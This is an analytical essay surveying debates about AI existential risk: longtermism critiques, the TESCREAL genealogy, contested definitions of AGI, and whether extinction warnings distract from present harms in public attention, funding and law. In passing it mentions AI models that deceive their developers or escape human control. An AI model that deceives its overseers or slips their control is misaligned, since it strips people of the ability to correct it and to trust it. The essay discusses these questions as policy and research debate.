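Cremer and Kemp's evidence that few people share these values is fairly thin. It draws on the 2009 PhilPapers survey, in which 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Only some of those would be total utilitarians. But in the same survey deontology got 25.9 percent and virtue ethics 18.2, so every major theory was a minority view.

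On transhumanism, Cremer and Kemp cite a 2007 survey of members of the World Transhumanist Association. It drew 760 responses, 90 percent of them from men, and the median age was in the early thirties. Because the survey covered only members, it doesn't show how many other people would like to live for centuries, which Cremer and Kemp say is unknown.

Still, probably few people hold all three beliefs at once. Cremer and Kemp accept that a rare view may be correct. But they argue that nobody knows which moral theory is right, so it is risky for a field that advises governments on everyone's future to rely on one of them. The field does have some influence of this kind. A vision-setting report by the UN Secretary-General refers to existential risks, and Boris Johnson cited Ord while he was prime minister.

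### Can people stop a technology?

Cremer and Kemp accuse the field of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along a path that people can do little to change. Bostrom conjectured that unless technological development stops altogether, people will eventually acquire every important basic capability. Others argue that military and economic competition makes useful weapons and machines almost inevitable, or that trying to prevent them is a poor use of effort. Cremer and Kemp say that, in practice, researchers who hold any of these views rarely consider stopping development.

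They prefer Bostrom's proposal to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp ask why it would be easier to fine-tune the order in which the world develops many connected technologies than to ban a few of them. Developing a protective technology can be easier than enforcing a ban, because a single laboratory can develop a vaccine without anyone's permission, while a ban needs nearly everyone to comply. But slowing down a dangerous technology also needs cooperation.

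Cremer and Kemp's best example of restraint is weather warfare. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 convention prohibited hostile uses of such techniques. They say the convention seems to have curtailed further research. This shows that states can give up a military technology, but AI would be much harder to give up than weather modification, which was an unreliable weapon with few commercial buyers.

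Longtermists can accept long delays in developing technology, however. In *Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 paper, Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. But he rejects stopping forever, because he counts a permanent halt as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp call this a trap in which people must either develop technologies that might kill them or fail by never developing them.

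### Multiplying by very large numbers

Expected value is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Cremer and Kemp quote a calculation in which Bostrom gives a 1 percent chance to a future with 10⁵⁴ people in it. He concludes that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point does as much good as saving a billion lives a hundred billion times over. (On the figures as they quote them, the answer is a trillion times larger still.)

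A big enough prize can outweigh any improbability. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger claims to be a wizard and promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in exchange for your wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but if you give his story even a tiny probability, multiplying that probability by the payoff seems to imply that you should hand over the wallet. Cremer and Kemp know of no practical and consistent solution. They would like the field to ignore risks that fall below a set threshold of plausibility.

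People who worry about AI usually answer that they think the danger is large. Ozy Brennan defends them on this point in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in the magazine Asterisk. Brennan observes that no significant number of people have rearranged their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster from AI, and that philosophers in these circles treat Pascal's mugging as a problem to be solved. Cremer and Kemp had anticipated this answer. They think it meets the objection only if the estimates are reliable, and they doubt that anyone can test a figure such as Ord's one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in the next century.

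They also think the field is wrong to focus on whether a single hazard could kill everyone. Specialists in disasters and climate look at how a hazard combines with people's exposure, vulnerability and response. For example, a modest volcanic eruption can do enormous damage if it hits critical infrastructure. Concentrating on complete stories of extinction favors AI over climate change, because there is less evidence about AI to limit what people can imagine.

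### When the remedy does harm

"Response risk" is the danger that an attempt to prevent a catastrophe itself causes harm. Cremer and Kemp take the term from risk assessment, where the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses the idea. Governments have a long record of using emergencies to gain power, and extinction would be the greatest emergency. Cremer and Kemp point out that fear of sudden nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after accounting for the size of the disaster.

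Cremer and Kemp's main example from the field is Bostrom's 2019 "vulnerable world hypothesis". Bostrom imagines a technology so dangerous and so easy to use that civilisation would collapse unless somebody watched everyone. People might have to wear "freedom tags" with cameras and microphones, while "freedom officers" monitored the recordings and could send the police. Bostrom says such a world would need this surveillance, but he doesn't say that we live in one. Cremer and Kemp worry that an aspiring autocrat would ignore that condition and impose the surveillance anyway.

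Cremer and Kemp say that, for AI, the risky response may be to build it. Ord ranks AI as the largest source of existential risk in the next hundred years, yet he recommends research on aligned AGI and pays much less attention to delaying or halting its development. A moratorium also carries risks. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, wants one, but Brennan objects that it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a worldwide halt without some threat of force. Cremer and Kemp face the same difficulty, because if a dangerous AI is easy to build in secret, banning it and building it safely may both require a lot of surveillance.

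### Their proposals

Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the field into four subjects. Scientists would study what could cause global catastrophes and, separately, what could cause extinction. Philosophers would study why extinction would be bad and, separately, what kinds of society are worth having. A researcher could then estimate the chance that an engineered virus kills everyone without first deciding whether humanity ought to settle other galaxies. Cremer and Kemp also want researchers to state their moral and factual assumptions and to learn from disaster research.

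Their most ambitious proposal is to make the field's judgements democratic by recruiting people with different values and training, surveying the public, and putting policy recommendations before deliberative assemblies of ordinary citizens. They think this would be fairer and produce better answers. For the second claim they rely on Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed with a mathematical model that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the individually best ones. But everyone in that model agrees on what counts as a better solution. People who disagree about whether to become posthuman don't share that standard, so the model is better support for including more kinds of expert than for voting on values.

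### Publication and its critics

*Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how hard it was to publish the paper. The published text was version 28, and more than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. Some reviewers told Cremer and Kemp that the community was already diverse and that no techno-utopian approach existed. According to Cremer, the same people then tried to stop publication, mostly because they feared offending funders. Cremer and Kemp didn't know whether the fear was justified. They say they lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper.

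Several funders replied under Cremer's post. One, signing as Will, apologised for what Cremer and Kemp had been through and offered to pay for more criticism of the same kind. Another wrote that whoever had warned them did not speak for Open Philanthropy. These replies are good evidence of what the funders intended. But researchers who depend on a few donors may keep quiet even without a threat, so fear of losing funding could still have had an effect. Cremer doesn't name the people who applied the pressure, so readers can't hear their side.

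Cremer also proposed reforms to effective altruism, including breaking up the largest funding bodies, giving ordinary members some control over grants, protecting whistle-blowers and making funding decisions transparent.

Other commenters criticized the paper. One thought that it tried to cover too much, often gave citations where it needed arguments, and left out the case for steering technology rather than banning it. This commenter also asked how a democratic process would include future generations, who can't vote. This is a serious gap, because a public that votes only in its own interest could be as careless about the future as any elite. Cremer and Kemp had remarked that people who value virtue, freedom or equality might not find a future without industry so terrible. Another commenter replied that nearly half of all children might die in such a future.

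### Counting only people now alive

The strongest reply to Cremer and Kemp is that people can want to prevent extinction without accepting the techno-utopian approach. Extinction would kill everyone's children, break obligations to earlier and later generations, and end every tradition and project that people care about. Even someone who gives no weight to future people can object to killing everyone alive.

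Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that AI kills all 8.2 billion people now alive:

0.01 × 8,200,000,000 = 82,000,000

A 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone alive amounts to 82 million expected deaths, around the number of people who died in the Second World War. The calculation leaves out future people, digital minds and the settlement of space. Anyone who thinks 1 percent is about right has a strong reason to care about AI risk.

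But 82 million expected deaths is a finite number that can be compared with the toll of other problems. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so at that rate it would take about 137 years to kill as many. Which problem should come first depends on how much a given amount of money would reduce each. If the chance of extinction is one in a million, the expected number of deaths falls to 8,200, which is terrible but smaller than the toll of many problems that get little attention. Reducing the risk by Bostrom's billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would save less than one ten-billionth of a life by this count.

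So the reply justifies concern about extinction, but not the claim that preventing it should take priority over everything else. That claim requires either counting the enormous number of people who might live later, or showing that the danger is large and that money reduces it unusually well. The calculation also doesn't apply to the billion sustainable years, because nobody dies early in them.

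Cremer and Kemp accept much of this. They write that many moral theories give reasons to worry about extinction, and deny only that those theories support strong longtermism. Brennan goes further, saying that the real disagreement is about facts, because anyone who expects AI to kill us within 30 years will worry about it whatever their philosophy. That is true of many people who fear AI, but it applies less to questions such as whether humanity may decide never to build superintelligence. The answer to that question depends a great deal on whether one thinks a future without superintelligence would be a catastrophe.

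### The eugenics genealogy

In 2024 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru published a much harsher critique. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and is a leading figure in AI ethics, the research community that formed around present harms, fairness and accountability. She and Torres argue on the project's DAIR web page, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, that the values behind much of the drive for AGI are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century".

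TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists want posthumans to spread through space, singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and the rationalists are the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing. Jaiswal (2025) writes in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that Gebru and Torres's paper drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative journalism about money and personal connections, and histories of eugenics.

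Gebru and Torres begin their genealogy with Francis Galton and his followers, who wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. From the 1990s, new genetic technology made it possible in theory to improve people within one generation. Transhumanism connects the two periods. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society soon afterwards. Gebru and Torres also point to a preoccupation with IQ, racist remarks by prominent people, and a shared belief that technology will bring either paradise or the apocalypse.

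Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats people who discuss the same ideas as if they held the same beliefs. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Gebru and Torres acknowledge this, as Jaiswal notes, but still maintain that the ideologies drive the race to build AGI. Brennan also thinks Torres mistakes philosophers' thought experiments for plans.

But Brennan finds the label useful in one respect. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Andreessen described himself as a "TESCREAList" on Twitter for a while, according to Torres's Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Their shared assumption is better evidence of narrowing than most critics offer, because it concerns the future people hope for.

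The claim about what drives the race is harder to support. Researchers had made human-level AI their goal by 1955, decades before most of these movements existed. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says the term AGI caught on among researchers who were frustrated that colleagues were building systems for single tasks, such as the chess computer Deep Blue. The term also has ties to these movements, since Ben Goertzel, who popularised it, later wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*. But a company can also pursue AGI because it expects to make a fortune, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, is pursuing it too. To show that ideology is the cause, Gebru and Torres would need evidence that investors and engineers would have chosen differently without it.

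Their best argument, which doesn't depend on the charge of eugenics, is that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose but can't properly test one whose uses nobody has defined. It appears in the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces. For example, a company can check whether software reads X-rays accurately, but it can't check in advance everything that people might do with a machine meant for any task. Safety researchers who fear superintelligence have much the same worry, although the accusation of eugenics makes them less likely to listen. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) had already listed the ideological charge among the grievances between AI ethics and alignment researchers, noting that some critics see "a flawed ideology" at the core of alignment research. *Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on the genealogy to argue that the "humanity" AI safety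 promises to save leaves out Black people.

### What a definition of AGI decides

Critics of AGI can make their target look more uniform than it is, and Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, count Gebru and Torres among those who run this risk. They compared definitions of AGI and human-level AI and sorted them by the choices they contain. "Intelligence", they argue, is a word like "health": it describes something and also praises it, so whoever defines it has to decide which abilities are worth having. Some of the choices are:

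| Question | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks matter? | Work with economic value (OpenAI) | Also things that people value for other reasons (*Levels of AGI*, by Google DeepMind researchers) |
| Must the system act in the physical world? | No (*Levels of AGI*) | Yes: it should walk into an average American home and make coffee (Steve Wozniak) |
| Is intelligence a property of individuals? | Yes (most AI benchmarks) | Groups have it too, even humanity as a whole (Bostrom) |
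| Does intelligence include choosing good goals? | No, only achieving the goals one has (Bostrom) | Yes, an intelligent system could question its goals |

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Almost every word reflects a choice. "Highly autonomous" favours machines that work alone over tools that help a person work. "Outperform humans" sets machines against people, but leaves open whether they must beat an average worker or the best in the world. "Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages. "Economically valuable" raises the largest question, because it clearly covers a nurse who is paid to look after a stranger, but much less clearly a daughter who looks after her father for nothing.

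According to reports in December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on an even narrower test, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. A sufficiently profitable advertising system might meet this test even though a system that cured a disease and was given away would not.

The question about goals bears on the standard argument for AI risk. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence can serve almost any goal, which fits a definition of intelligence as skill at getting what one wants. If intelligence also included judging which goals are worth having, a machine that turned the world into paperclips would not count as superintelligent. The machine would be just as dangerous under this definition, but the definition could change what researchers try to build. They might, for instance, aim for a system that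 can object to a bad instruction, though many safety researchers fear an AI that rejects its instructions.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the people AI will affect to help define what it should become. They doubt that openness alone is enough, and use the IPCC as their example. Governments review its summary for policymakers, but 89 percent of the reviews come from developed countries, and a layperson can't do much with a published emissions figure without knowing how carbon accounting works. They mention elected representatives and citizens' assemblies as alternatives to a referendum on every technical question.

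### AGI as a research goal

A larger group then argued that researchers should give up AGI as their guiding aim. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse. People believe they agree on a goal when they mean different things by it. Vague concepts encourage bad experiments, because almost any result can count as progress. People mistake value judgements for technical ones. Money, fashion and luck decide which goals researchers pursue. Developers call a system "general" and put off deciding what it is for. The field leaves out affected communities, experts from other disciplines and researchers who can't afford the computing power.

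They recommend that researchers set many specific goals, that more kinds of people help choose them, and that computing power go to a wider range of projects. They admit they can't rule out the alternative of keeping AGI as the goal and defining it better. But they object that people like AGI because it gives the whole field a single purpose, and they think the field should have several. They also expect the word to attract hype however carefully anyone defines it.

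The paper gives better evidence that these problems exist than that the focus on AGI is making them worse. Researchers chased benchmark scores and ignored other disciplines before AGI was fashionable, and the paper doesn't measure how much its popularity has added to these problems. The paper's engineering argument has also become harder to defend, because the proofs and security discoveries of 2026 suggest that a general system can achieve specific things that nobody built it for. One of the paper's own examples supports both sides of the debate. For decades most researchers neglected neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, while industry invested in a rival approach. The success of the minority who persisted shows why a field should not rely on one idea, but the systems that came out of their work are also the reason companies now invest so much in AGI.

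## 2023 to 2025: whether extinction warnings crowd out other concerns

The arguments about values and definitions took place mostly among researchers. In 2023 the fear of superintelligence reached heads of government, and critics made the more practical complaint that warnings about extinction were drawing attention, money and legislation away from the harm AI was already doing.

### How the warnings reached governments

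OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter that Bengio and Musk signed. It called for a six-month pause on more powerful models. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023). The letter also mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, but researchers who study the present harms of AI attacked it for dwelling on speculative ones.

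On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence statement on extinction. It proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about a pause could all sign it. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, none of whom had signed the pause letter, signed the statement alongside Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

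Politicians quickly began discussing the subject. O'Shaughnessy reports that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, referred to the threat of "superintelligent" AI after meeting company heads, and that President Biden described an Oval Office discussion about whether AI could overtake human thinking. Superintelligence also came up in Congress and at the UN Security Council.

Sunak then held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration. The guests included company heads and the Future of Life Institute, but also critics of the industry such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. More than a hundred unions, charities and other groups complained in an open letter that the government had left out the people AI affects most.

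Three of the summit's four discussions of risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. The other covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that existing international bodies and national laws were better placed to deal with bias and lost jobs. That division is reasonable if those bodies do address these problems, but the time spent on loss of control still left less time at the summit for other concerns.

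### The distraction argument

O'Shaughnessy gave a careful version of the argument two months before the summit. He argued that governments could in theory deal with present and hypothetical risks at the same time, but that limited time, money and political capital force them to choose. His examples show how companies can benefit from that choice. The voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with leading developers in 2023 applied only to models more powerful than any then available, and included little about the reliability or economic effects of products already on sale. When Altman testified before Congress, he proposed licences for powerful AI that were "not for what these models are capable of today", and he brushed off questions about privacy and copyright.

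In December 2025, O'Sullivan went further and said that the distraction is deliberate. His best point is that predicting a dramatic enough future makes ordinary reform look pointless. Amazon's warehouse workers carry devices that direct their movements and monitor their bathroom breaks, but there seems little reason to reorganise the warehouse if machines will soon do all the work. He also argues that predictions of AGI attract the investment that helps bring it about.

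The argument that extinction warnings crowd out other concerns depends on at least one of three claims: people who hear about extinction worry less about present harms, funders pay for work on extinction instead of work on present harms, or legislators write rules for future systems instead of present ones. The warnings could have any of these effects even if everyone who gives them is sincere, so there is no need to prove that anyone intends to distract the public, which would be hard. Testing any of the claims means comparing our world with one in which nobody gave the warnings, so any evidence will be indirect.

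### Public attention

The best evidence on whether extinction warnings draw attention away from other concerns comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). It reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, made up of 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select a favorable result afterwards.

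One group read the headlines and opening lines of five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate dangers such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across topics. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

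The extinction headlines made people take extinction more seriously. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm rose by 0.28 in February and 0.25 in June. If the headlines also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. They changed as follows:

| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
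| Capability (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran, since running many tests produces some effects by chance. After the correction, only the rise of 0.18 is statistically significant, and it is the opposite of what distraction would produce. The fall of 0.42, which just misses the 0.05 threshold (P = 0.051), is the result most favourable to the critics because it suggests that readers of extinction headlines thought immediate harms would matter less. But it didn't recur in the larger June experiment, whose results rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a fall of more than about 0.2 points.

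The experiments measured the responses of people who had just read five headlines, whereas the warnings of 2023 went on for months. The control group had also lived through that coverage, so comparing the groups wouldn't show whether it had already distracted the public. Participants rated each danger separately and could call all of them serious, but a senator with time for one bill or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose among them. Hoes is more cautious than her paper's title, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* only that the discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

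*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites Google search data from a longer period, which show that interest in AI ethics grew or held steady after the warnings. In a statistical model of searches from January 2022 onwards, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. Searches for most other topics barely changed. This is weak evidence, because a single event, such as the release of a new chatbot, could have driven several kinds of search at once.

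The public may not have paid enough attention to extinction for it to displace many other concerns. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the pause letter, the extinction statement and the summit. Donors had mostly been trying to reach elite institutions, not the public. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), they spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging those institutions to take existential risk seriously. If the warnings distracted anyone, it was probably funders and officials, whom Hoes and Gilardi didn't study.

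### Money

The grants on record don't show that organisations working on present harms lost money. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, less than three months after the extinction statement, it gave the league $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Its grants to Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. On 1 November 2023, as the summit opened, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, with no deadline.

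These are a few grants to well-known organisations, and foundations often take months to decide, so a change of priorities might not have shown up by the end of 2023. But the donors who funded work on extinction risk were mostly different people. Many came from effective altruism, and without AI risk they would more likely have funded malaria nets or pandemic research than audits of hiring software.

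Work on other concerns could lose more in talent than in grants. O'Sullivan says that young researchers follow money and prestige towards superintelligence, though he gives no figures. O'Shaughnessy points out that many companies laid off their "responsible AI" teams while they were making promises about future models. Those layoffs are consistent with the claim that superintelligence distracts from other concerns, but technology companies were laying off all kinds of staff at the time.

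### Law

O'Sullivan's claims about law are the easiest to check because the texts are public. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. O'Sullivan accepts that the order mentions civil rights and labour, but says its strongest obligations fall on the developers of large models, who must share technical information and show that their models stay within specified safety limits.

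The order contained no such limits. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to tell the government how they trained any model that used more than 10²⁶ operations, how they protected it from theft, and how it did on safety tests. Under these rules, a company could still release a model that did badly on every test. The order's definition of a dangerous model also went beyond runaway machines to include models that help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

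O'Sullivan is right about where the order was toughest on companies. Its sections on workers and civil rights mostly asked departments for reports and guidance. The Secretary of Labor, for instance, had to publish best practices that employers could ignore. But the order was stricter about the government's own use of AI. It called for minimum safeguards where that use affected people's rights or safety, such as checks for discrimination and the chance to have a human reconsider a decision. The uneven treatment of companies also reflects the limits of a president's power. The Defense Production Act already allowed Biden to demand reports on large models, but he could not write a new labour law by himself.

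Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*), which ended its provisions on both present harms and large models. Some voluntary oversight of large models has since returned. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order from June 2026, directs officials to design a scheme in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other partners get them. The order focuses mainly on cybersecurity.

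In 2021, two years before the pause letter, the European Commission proposed its AI Act, with rules for present uses of AI that graded systems by the risk they pose. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that legislators later added a chapter on general-purpose models. They kept the older rules, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that newer concerns crowd out existing ones. The chapter covers models that people already use, such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini, although O'Sullivan says it deals with risks "anticipated at some unknown point in the future".

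Later events look much more like what the critics predicted. Software that screens CVs, marks exams or assesses loan applications was due to come under the Act's high-risk rules in August 2026, as Euronews (2025) reported. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these rules to December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU's AI Office still got its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*.

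So Europe delayed the rules on hiring and credit but kept those on large models on schedule. Fear of extinction doesn't seem to be the reason. The Commission presented the amendment as a way to simplify regulation, and a wish to save businesses money explains the delay well enough. The amendment also bans AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

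California is a poor example for the critics. In 2024, as Swoboda and colleagues point out, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. (He signed a milder law on large models the following year.)

### What the argument assumes

Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, break the distraction argument into steps. Swoboda's co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, lets companies turn the discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. If it does all this, it distracts from present harms.

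For each effect, they ask whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They find little support for these claims. For example, investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives are also prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually play down the risks.

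This version is easier to attack than O'Shaughnessy's, which assumes only that officials have limited time and political capital and doesn't depend on hype or investment. Swoboda and colleagues answer that attention is not always zero-sum, since worry about one danger of AI can make people look for others. They concede that there are some trade-offs, since removing bias from training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent extinction.

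Swoboda and colleagues also examine an argument that would make special work on superintelligence mostly unnecessary. If AI can destroy us only through human failings, such as carelessness, malice or bad regulation, we can reduce the danger by correcting those failings, which we should do anyway. They reply that if every mistake counts as a human failing, the claim is true of any technology and gives no guidance. Somebody still has to study catastrophes to find out which failings could lead to them.

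The distraction argument also tends to assume that two camps are competing for the same resources. Bristow and colleagues think this is wrong, even though safety and ethics researchers often work apart. People also disagree about whether anyone can measure intelligence, whether publishing powerful models is dangerous, and whether AI companies' power is undemocratic, and their answers don't divide them neatly into two groups. Both supposed camps distrust the companies and support many of the same policies, such as impact assessments. An outside audit could catch both a model that discriminates and one that deceives its developers.

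Experts still disagree about how serious the existential risk from AI is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that their views on when to build AGI strongly tracked how serious they thought the risk was. Reading about AI safety changed their positions only modestly, if at all. Bristow and colleagues also see the likelihood of uncontrollable AI as one of the main disagreements between ethics and alignment researchers. This disagreement probably matters more than the one over whether extinction warnings distract from other concerns, because people who think the danger is imaginary will regard any time spent on it as wasted.

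### Whether the warnings move people to act

Some people who fear extinction now think talking about it is bad politics. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists concerned with AI safety. In October 2025 they and their colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six topics: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

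Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last of the six themes overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. A parent can much more easily imagine a lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

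The test shows which messages people prefer, not whether any of them would get people to act, such as by signing a petition or calling a representative. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message that ranks last can also still have some effect.

Other studies suggest that warnings about extinction do change minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development leads to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 percent before the talk to 70 percent after it. These attendees had chosen to come and were already unusually worried. In a small pilot experiment by Wilson, participants spent an average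 of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 80 percent said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. Neither result shows that people acted on their views afterwards.

Polls conflict on the trend. Trippenbach and colleagues say concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60 percent. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Seismic Foundation figures showing a fall from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Differently worded questions might explain the gap.

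Trippenbach and colleagues hope that worry about jobs and children will create demand for laws that also make catastrophe less likely. This reverses the distraction argument, since campaigners who fear extinction would be using present harms to get the public's attention. They risk winning only the laws the public asks for, such as a ban on chatbots posing as a child's friend, which would not stop a company from training a superintelligence.

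## 2024 to 2026: how closed the research community is

Critics had long called AI safety a closed community, mostly based on anecdotes. From 2024, other researchers studied the people who had issued the warnings, which provided some evidence to test this claim.

### How a newcomer joins

A 2024 article by Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues traced the AI safety community through its forums, forecasts, papers and prizes. It opens with an imaginary computer science student at an American university. With the forecasts and prizes added, her path goes roughly like this.

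A student worries about the ethics of the technology she is learning to build, so she joins a campus group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The group leads her to forums where people debate how AI will shape humanity's future. Many of them want to do as much good as possible, and careers advisers in the same circles encourage her to work on the risks of AI. Forecasts that human-level AI may be only a few years away make a long academic apprenticeship look like a waste of time. She takes a job at a company that builds language models, and in the evenings she reads papers from the forums on how to make them safer. She can also enter a competition that offers prize money for work on a problem that people in the field consider important, and doing well would help her become known to them.

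Nobody forces her to do this, but by the end her friends, reading and job prospects all come from one network. Deciding that its main ideas are wrong would hurt her socially and professionally.

Ahmed and her colleagues describe these practices without counting people, and they deliberately don't examine other research communities. An economics student may also join a society, take careers advice from economists, read papers before anyone has reviewed them and compete for prizes that economists award. So the study shows how AI safety works as a community, but it can't show that AI safety is more closed than other fields. Critics have sometimes used it to support larger claims. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites it while asserting that this culture drives much of today's research and policymaking, which would take a count of people and decisions to establish. Ahmed isn't a neutral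 observer either. She has worked at the AI Now Institute, according to Princeton CITP's announcement of a talk on the research.

According to Transformer, applications to MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, grew about twentyfold in three years, and the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

### Size, money and location

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people work full-time on AI safety, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 do technical research and 500 work on policy, governance and advocacy. The estimates draw on team pages, LinkedIn and publications, followed by what the post calls "an intuitive guess" for each organisation. The total is probably too low. One commenter thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30, and another noticed that each revision had also raised the estimates for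 earlier years. Even at twice the estimated size, the field would be small for a subject that heads of government discuss.

The people on the list are more varied than critics suggest. The largest employer of technical researchers is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, with 50 people. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta together have 90, about 15 percent of the technical researchers, and university groups have roughly a fifth. The policy half of the list includes 50 people at the European AI Office and 15 at the AI Now Institute, who might not consider themselves part of the same field as Yudkowsky.

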